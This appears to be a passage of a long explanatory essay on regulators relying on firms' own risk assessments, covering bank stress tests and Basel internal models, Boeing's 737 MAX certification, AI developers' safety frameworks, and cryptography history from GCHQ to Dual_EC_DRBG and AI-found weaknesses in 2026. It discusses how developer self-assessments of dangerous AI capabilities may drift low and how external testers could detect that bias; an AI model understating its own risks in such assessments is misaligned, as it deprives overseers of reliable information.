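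| Business loans of $70bn, losing 50% of each default | 12% default: $4.2bn | 8% default: $2.8bn |
| Total losses | $9.0bn | $6.4bn |
| Fall in capital after income of $5.5bn | $3.5bn | $0.9bn |
| Buffer, including dividends | 4.0% | 1.4%, raised to 2.5% |
| Required capital ratio | 8.5% | 7.0% |

The bank's model would free $1.5 billion for shareholders. The Fed can reject the bank's figures because it has its own.

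In the real test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708 billion of losses, which would lower the banks' combined capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) reports that Capital One, a large credit card lender, would lose 21.8 per cent of its card loans. Its capital ratio would fall by 3.3 points to 11.0 per cent, still well above the minimum.

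### How a lower estimate cuts required capital

The first Basel agreement, which regulators from the major economies reached in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups. A loan to a shaky company needed as much capital as a loan to a solid one, so banks had a reason to prefer the shaky company, which paid more interest. Basel II tried to correct this by tying capital to each borrower's risk. Regulators let large banks estimate that risk because the banks knew their own borrowers best.

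The required capital for a loan is its size × its risk weight × 8 per cent. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100 per cent. A bank with an approved model instead estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and puts it into a formula that the regulators wrote. The resulting capital is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

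The table shows the results for an unsecured €100 million loan with two and a half years to run, assuming the bank would lose 45 per cent of the money in a default.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach, no estimate | 100% | €8.0m |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4m |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6m |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0m |

Cutting the estimate from 1 to 0.5 per cent saves €1.8 million of capital. Cutting it further to 0.25 per cent saves almost as much, so a bank gains most from setting its estimates too low for the borrowers it considers safest.

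### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data from the Bundesbank's loan register for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 had applied to use their own models, and those 45 made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others still waiting. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for approved groups affected how much capital it had to hold. Suppose a manufacturer had borrowed from two banks and only one of the loans had moved to the new rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the manufacturer would default within a year, but only the bank whose loan had moved could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

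For the same firm in the same year, the default estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not yet affect it. At the typical level of risk, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The estimates that affected capital averaged 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of these borrowers defaulted each year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent and the default rate was 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed roughly €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent, if the formula had used actual default rates, which is too large a gap to come from small errors in a few models.

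The errors were largest where banks had most to gain. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates for the same firm than better capitalised banks did. Banks also charged more interest on loans under the new rules, an average of 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the default rates, because Behn and colleagues had to work them out from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

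The problem was mostly in new loans. The banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that nobody else could verify. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and there is also a more innocent explanation. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a firm can offer it the best terms, so it wins the business and its estimate is the one that enters the register.

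German supervisors could refuse a model and had staff who understood the mathematics. But some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined the models one at a time and didn't routinely see the interest rates. The researchers had hindsight and could look at all the banks together.

### Limits on the banks' models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, completed a revision called Basel III. It set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and an "output floor", which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard approach. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its basic capital requirement from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. The EU began to phase in the floor in 2025.

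The floor works even if supervisors can't find the mistake in a model. But it also requires extra capital from a bank whose loans really are very safe, which partly restores the old reason to prefer riskier borrowers.

European supervisors have also become more willing to correct banks' models. In *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank working paper, Beyer and Kund count 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with an order for the bank to assume more risk in its calculations until it fixed a fault. For example, an inspector might require a bank to multiply its default estimates by a set factor. Together these orders required more than €10 billion of extra capital, while the central bank's fines came to only €44.3 million. The faults that led to the most extra capital mainly concerned how banks handled their data. These inspections are good evidence of independence, because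 supervisors contradicted the banks on technical points and made them hold more capital as a result.

### Examiners who held back

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many Wall Street banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had performed before the financial crisis. One supervisor told Beim's team in an interview, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

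Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump* recounts that examiners inside the banks needed bankers' cooperation to get information, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) adds that examiners found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers did not back them. Some of the people Beim's team interviewed blamed a lack of training and seniority, so timidity does not fully explain the examiners' deference. The evidence consists of employees' explanations after a disaster, and can't show how many losses a bolder team would have prevented.

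Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank popular with technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

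The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the ones they found. The Fed also blamed looser rules and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners less assertive. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so blaming earlier policy was convenient for him. Still, the 31 warnings show that the Fed's staff had put many of the bank's problems in writing before it failed.

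A stress test would probably not have saved the bank. The bank was not due to take its first one until 2024, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall, which would have raised the value of its bonds. The Fed had concentrated on a different kind of failure from the one that occurred, as nuclear regulators had before Three Mile Island.

### The Fed opens its models to the banks

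Banks had long complained that they could not see the stress-test models that set their capital requirements. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, soon after it announced changes to the test. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the models in full and invite comments on its scenarios and any important change to a model before using it. Michelle Bowman, who had replaced Barr as head of supervision, acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the proposal, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. She also argued that the old system was volatile and gave banks no proper way to appeal.

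In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments, so the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that public comment would make the tests stagnate and that the freeze was already an example of this.

The Fed approved the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on total capital (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

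Orrick (2025) reports Barr's main objection, that a bank with full knowledge of the models could "game the results". If a published model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, for example, banks can make more of those loans without needing enough capital to cover them. Behn and colleagues similarly doubt that official models would have worked much better in Germany, because banks adapt to any rule they know. But publication lets academics look for mistakes, and outsiders have to take a secret official model on trust, as the Fed does with a secret bank model. The Fed still writes the models and makes the final decision, so it has given up much less than the Basel II regulators did.

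The Fed is also reducing its supervision. In October 2025 it told staff that it would shrink its supervision division by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026, and in November it published instructions for examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedures. That focus might have helped with Silicon Valley Bank, where the warning about the serious risk was one of many. But fewer examiners will have less time to find such risks. Barr warned in a June 2026 speech that lighter supervision and lower capital could produce a "sugar high" of lending (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

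### When the firm assesses itself

In aviation, too, a capable regulator has handed assessment to the firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. False sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. The FAA had engineers and could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had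 delegated much of the work from which its engineers would have learned what to question.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use if a model has them. These frameworks most resemble the banks' internal models under Basel II, because the firm estimates the risk of its own product and a low estimate saves it money. An AI developer with a low estimate can release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards. The German study suggests that such estimates can become too low without anyone lying. A developer's staff might choose the more favourable interpretation of an unclear test result, or leave out a concern that the test was not designed to record.

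In some respects developers have more freedom than the banks had. Banks supplied the estimates that went into the Basel capital formula, but regulators wrote the formula and had to approve each model before a bank could use it. Developers choose which dangerous abilities to test for, which thresholds to set and which tests to use, and they can revise all of these choices. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them.

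A developer's estimates are also much harder to check than a bank's. Thousands of German borrowers defaulted, so researchers could compare the banks' predictions with what happened. If a developer's framework works, the disaster it describes never occurs, so researchers can't tell from the record whether the developer was careful or lucky. The Bundesbank could also require every bank to report its loans, whereas the British and American AI testers can't compel a developer to show them anything.

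AI regulation has no equivalent of the standard approach either. Supervisors who distrust a bank's model can fall back on fixed risk weights, and the output floor does this automatically. A similar rule for AI would require a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own tests showed. It would sometimes burden harmless models, as the output floor burdens banks whose loans are safe.

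With access to the models, AISI could still look for this kind of bias by repeating a developer's tests and comparing the scores. Random errors should fall in both directions across several models. If the developer's estimates of danger were consistently lower than AISI's, that would be the same kind of evidence that exposed the German banks.

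## Cryptography: when the state knew more than industry

For decades, governments knew things about cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, that neither universities nor companies did. Signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications and protect their own government's, employed most of the people who worked on the subject full time and forbade them to publish. These agencies include Britain's GCHQ and the American National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952. Bank supervisors, by contrast, learn their methods from universities, and reactor regulators learned theirs alongside the companies that worked for the state.

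### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which armies sent by courier. A group of 1,000 people needed 499,500 keys for every pair to be able to talk privately.

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, looked for a way to send secret messages without sharing a key beforehand after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. In the scheme it described, the person receiving a phone call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so the caller needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis showed in an internal report that a cipher could in principle work the same way, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and found a practical method within weeks. He later recalled that it took him about half an hour at home, where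 he wasn't allowed to write it down.

Cocks's method works as follows, with very small numbers.

1. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 33.
2. The sender wants to send the number 4. He raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 31.
3. The recipient subtracts one from each prime, which gives 2 and 10. The smallest number that both divide is 10. She looks for a number that, multiplied by 33 and divided by 10, leaves a remainder of 1, and finds 7 (33 × 7 = 231).
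4. She raises 31 to the 7th power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper sees 33 and 31 but needs the two prime factors of 33 to find the 7. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number, although mathematicians have worked on factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

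In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. For example, both could start with the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6 and announces the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other secretly picks 3 and announces the remainder for 5³, which is 10. The first then divides 10⁶ by 23, and the second divides 8³ by 23. Both get a remainder of 6, which becomes their key.

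Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the second method in 1976. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a more general version of Cocks's method, now called RSA. GCHQ had made little use of either method, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him only that outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. GCHQ kept both methods secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

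### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher that companies and civilian agencies could use. IBM offered one based on its earlier Lucifer cipher, some versions of which had a 128-bit key. The bureau had few cryptographers and asked the NSA to evaluate IBM's design.

According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards published in 1977, has 2⁵⁶ of them, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in 20 hours and would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. The same machine could have tried every 48-bit key in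 less than five minutes. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

Some critics also thought the cipher's eight substitution tables might contain a hidden weakness, because the NSA had reviewed them and IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen them. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message with part of the key and sends the result through the tables, each of which replaces six bits with four.

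The explanation came out only after Eli Biham and Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Suppose one message contains the bits 1011 and the other 1001, which differ only in the third place. Mixing in the key 0110 flips the second and third bits of both and gives 1101 and 1111, which still differ only in the third place. So even without the key, the attacker knows the difference that enters a table. If the table usually turns this difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can follow it through the rounds and use the result to test guesses at the key.

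In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, published the rules for its tables. For any input difference, a table's 64 inputs form 32 pairs, and at most 8 of these pairs could produce the same output difference. An attacker's best guess about one table is therefore right at most a quarter of the time, and ten such guesses in a row would all be right about once in a million attempts. If the tables had let each guess be right three-quarters of the time, all ten would be right about once in 18 attempts. Biham and Shamir needed roughly 140 trillion chosen messages to break the full cipher, so trying every key was easier in practice.

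Coppersmith wrote that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The critics had judged the key correctly using simple arithmetic, but they had been wrong about the tables, which could not be assessed without knowing the attack.

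By this account IBM's researchers found the attack themselves, so the state did not know more than every company. But IBM deferred to the NSA on whether publishing would harm the country. The designers may also have missed a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. The tables were not especially strong against it, and the NSA either didn't know about it in the 1970s or didn't think it mattered.

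The table shows how long each idea stayed secret before outsiders published it.

| Idea | Known in secret | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption with two primes | Cocks, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

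The table lists only cases in which outsiders caught up and someone then admitted to having been first, so it omits any in which an agency is still ahead.

### How outsiders caught up

DES gave academics a serious cipher to study in public, and from 1981 they had an annual conference. Companies began to sell cryptography and to challenge the NSA. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes a dispute in the early 1990s, when NIST proposed a digital signature method that the NSA had developed. Supporters of RSA, who had a rival product to protect, claimed that the method contained a back door. The government approved it in 1994.

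An outsider did find a flaw in the NSA's next design, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Before a call, the chip sent a block of data that identified it and contained the call's key, encrypted. The receiving chip would not work unless the block was valid, but it checked this with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values.

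Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype he had. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not use the block to find the call's key. The NSA had made its mistake in the system around the cipher, which Blaze had not broken. A researcher with access to the device could find that mistake without decades of secret knowledge. Few people bought the chip, and the government soon gave it up.

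NIST opened a public competition in 1997 to replace DES. Fifteen teams from around the world submitted ciphers, published their reasoning and tried to break one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA advised on the finalists, and in 2003 it approved AES for secret information and, with longer keys, top secret information. The American government now trusted its own secrets to a cipher designed by outside researchers.

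Agencies may still have led in other parts of the field. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, spyware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had forged a Microsoft certificate using an unpublished variant of a known mathematical attack. Academics had devised their own version several years before, so Flame's developers were at least close to the public frontier. Two years later GCHQ researchers described Soliloquy, a cipher they had invented and then abandoned after finding an attack on it. Academics had published a similar cipher in the meantime.

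### Dual_EC_DRBG and the review of 2014

NIST ran the AES competition in public but relied much more on the NSA for other standards. In 2006 it published four methods of generating the random numbers that ciphers use as keys. The NSA had developed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together to give further points on the curve.

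1. The generator holds a secret number, s.
2. It adds Q to itself s times to get the point sQ, and outputs most of the bits of one of that point's coordinates.
3. It uses the point sP to make its next secret number.
4. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d, which gives sP. They now know the next secret and can predict everything that follows.

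If s is 7 and d is 5, for instance, the attacker multiplies 7Q by 5 to get 35Q, which is the same point as 7P. The generator leaves 16 bits out of its output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes little time. 0xbadc0de's *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* explains that it is very easy to calculate P from d and Q but very hard to find d from P and Q. In practice, only whoever made the points could know d, and the NSA had supplied them.

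Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states flatly that the NSA inserted a back door. The NSA has never published d or said whether it kept the number, but few cryptographers have another explanation.

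NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how it made its standards. The panel reported in July 2014 that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and, if necessary, reject it. It also urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with academics. Here one part of the government knew more than another, and NIST deferred to the NSA although it was under no commercial pressure to do so. The NSA had more people, and the law required NIST to consult it. But the NSA also collected intelligence, so its interests differed from those of the people who would use the standard.

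NIST's elliptic-curve standards also came from the NSA. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, list the choices the NSA made in them, from the underlying prime numbers to the protocols. The security engineer Steve Weis made a freedom of information request about the origin of one set of numbers in the standards. NIST replied in 2019 that it had no documents, according to Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

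### The seeds that nobody could explain

The numbers Weis asked about were "seeds". Each of these curves has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. The designers got b by putting an arbitrary seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose the result except by trial and error. This was meant to prove that nobody had deliberately picked a weak curve. But the NSA could have secretly tried a vast number of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

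Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, remembered hashing a joke about himself and a colleague but could not recall the wording. He died in 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who maintains a widely used cryptography library, offered $12,288 for the original phrase.

Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. The model found the answer in under half an hour. The NSA had started an ordinary random-number generator from the computer's clock and tested its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a seed gave a usable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, repeated the procedure with his own program. The seed for P-256, the most widely used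 of these curves, was the 1,842nd the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could have chosen any of these as the starting time and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. A method that Bernstein and Lange described for planting a rare weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. It remains unexplained why the procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the origin of one seed for another family of curves is still unknown.

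Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) calls the result a "fun closing chapter" that requires no action. The company's model reconstructed something that the people who did the work had forgotten and that human searchers had missed, partly because they trusted Solinas's memory. It did not break a cipher. Thinking of the right procedure took some ingenuity, but Cook points out that much of the rest was brute force. The NSA may also have the answer in its archives and never have told anyone.

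The result also leaves open whether the NSA knew mathematics that outsiders did not. It shows that the NSA almost certainly did not choose an unusually weak curve, but an honest choice gives no protection if every curve of that size is weaker than outsiders think. Seven weeks later, this became a serious possibility.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, an assessment they said they had reached "in consultation with these technology companies".

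OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that unreleased models found the weaknesses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies won't publish their methods. The Information reported that OpenAI had already told its researchers to stop using its models on mathematics that might break encryption (quoted in int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*). In the 1970s, IBM kept an attack secret after talking to the NSA. This time the companies brought the attacks to the government, and both kept the details from the public.

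Outsiders have had to guess which ciphers are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda notes that the NSA told operators to look for curves such as P-256 but still accepted the larger P-384 and RSA. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, though in October he had recommended them over their main rival. The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can perform. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst replies that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA, so the list would look the same without a new attack. The advisory's wording alone doesn't settle the matter, but security expert Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that P-256 was broken.

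Nobody without access to classified information knows whether the NSA found the weakness first. Wang (2026) suspects that it did, in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait. But it said it was preparing for quantum computers, which would explain the advice even if it knew of no secret attack. If Wang is right, the agency was at least 11 years ahead of the public and the companies have now caught up. Otherwise, AI models found a weakness that one of the world's largest groups of mathematicians had missed.

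There is better public evidence that the AI companies have overtaken open research on some problems. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Skybrian quotes Anthropic's account of how its Mythos Preview model improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition.

The NSA depended on the companies to disclose what they had found, but it could probably check the findings itself. Checking an attack on a cipher is usually much easier than inventing one. A mathematician can follow the argument, or run the attack on a small curve and time it, without the model that discovered it. A developer's claim that its next model will be safe can't be tested as easily.

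NIST has been much less informative. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the statement seems to refer to a separate, published result and that NIST named no affected algorithm. Soghoian adds that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which is widely distrusted. NIST may know more than it is allowed to say. But 12 years after the review had urged NIST to become independent, the public still depended on the NSA, and now also on two companies.

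### Which of the state's advantages AI companies have

For most of the twentieth century, governments were almost the only buyers of strong ciphers, so they could tell manufacturers what to build and who must not know about it. The NSA lost much of this influence when banks, and later internet companies, wanted cryptography too. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so no government has the same influence over them through its purchases.

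Secrecy helped the agencies because they could read every academic paper while rarely publishing anything themselves. AI companies have a weaker version of this advantage. They use academic research and keep their best models to themselves, but their staff change employers, and open-weight models are only months behind, whereas the secret discoveries in cryptography stayed ahead of public research for years.

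The agencies also hired mathematicians before cryptography was an academic subject, so their potential competitors often worked for them. Soghoian notes that the NSA still claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. In AI, companies hired the experts first. Governments have since recruited some of them, but in much smaller numbers.

The theory of cryptography was also cheap, though codebreaking could need very expensive computers. One new employee put GCHQ four years ahead of the world after an evening spent thinking about prime numbers. The low cost helped the agencies' rivals just as much, since Diffie and Hellman could catch up without a government's budget. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars of computing power, so a few brilliant people are not enough for a government to take the lead or for academics to catch up.
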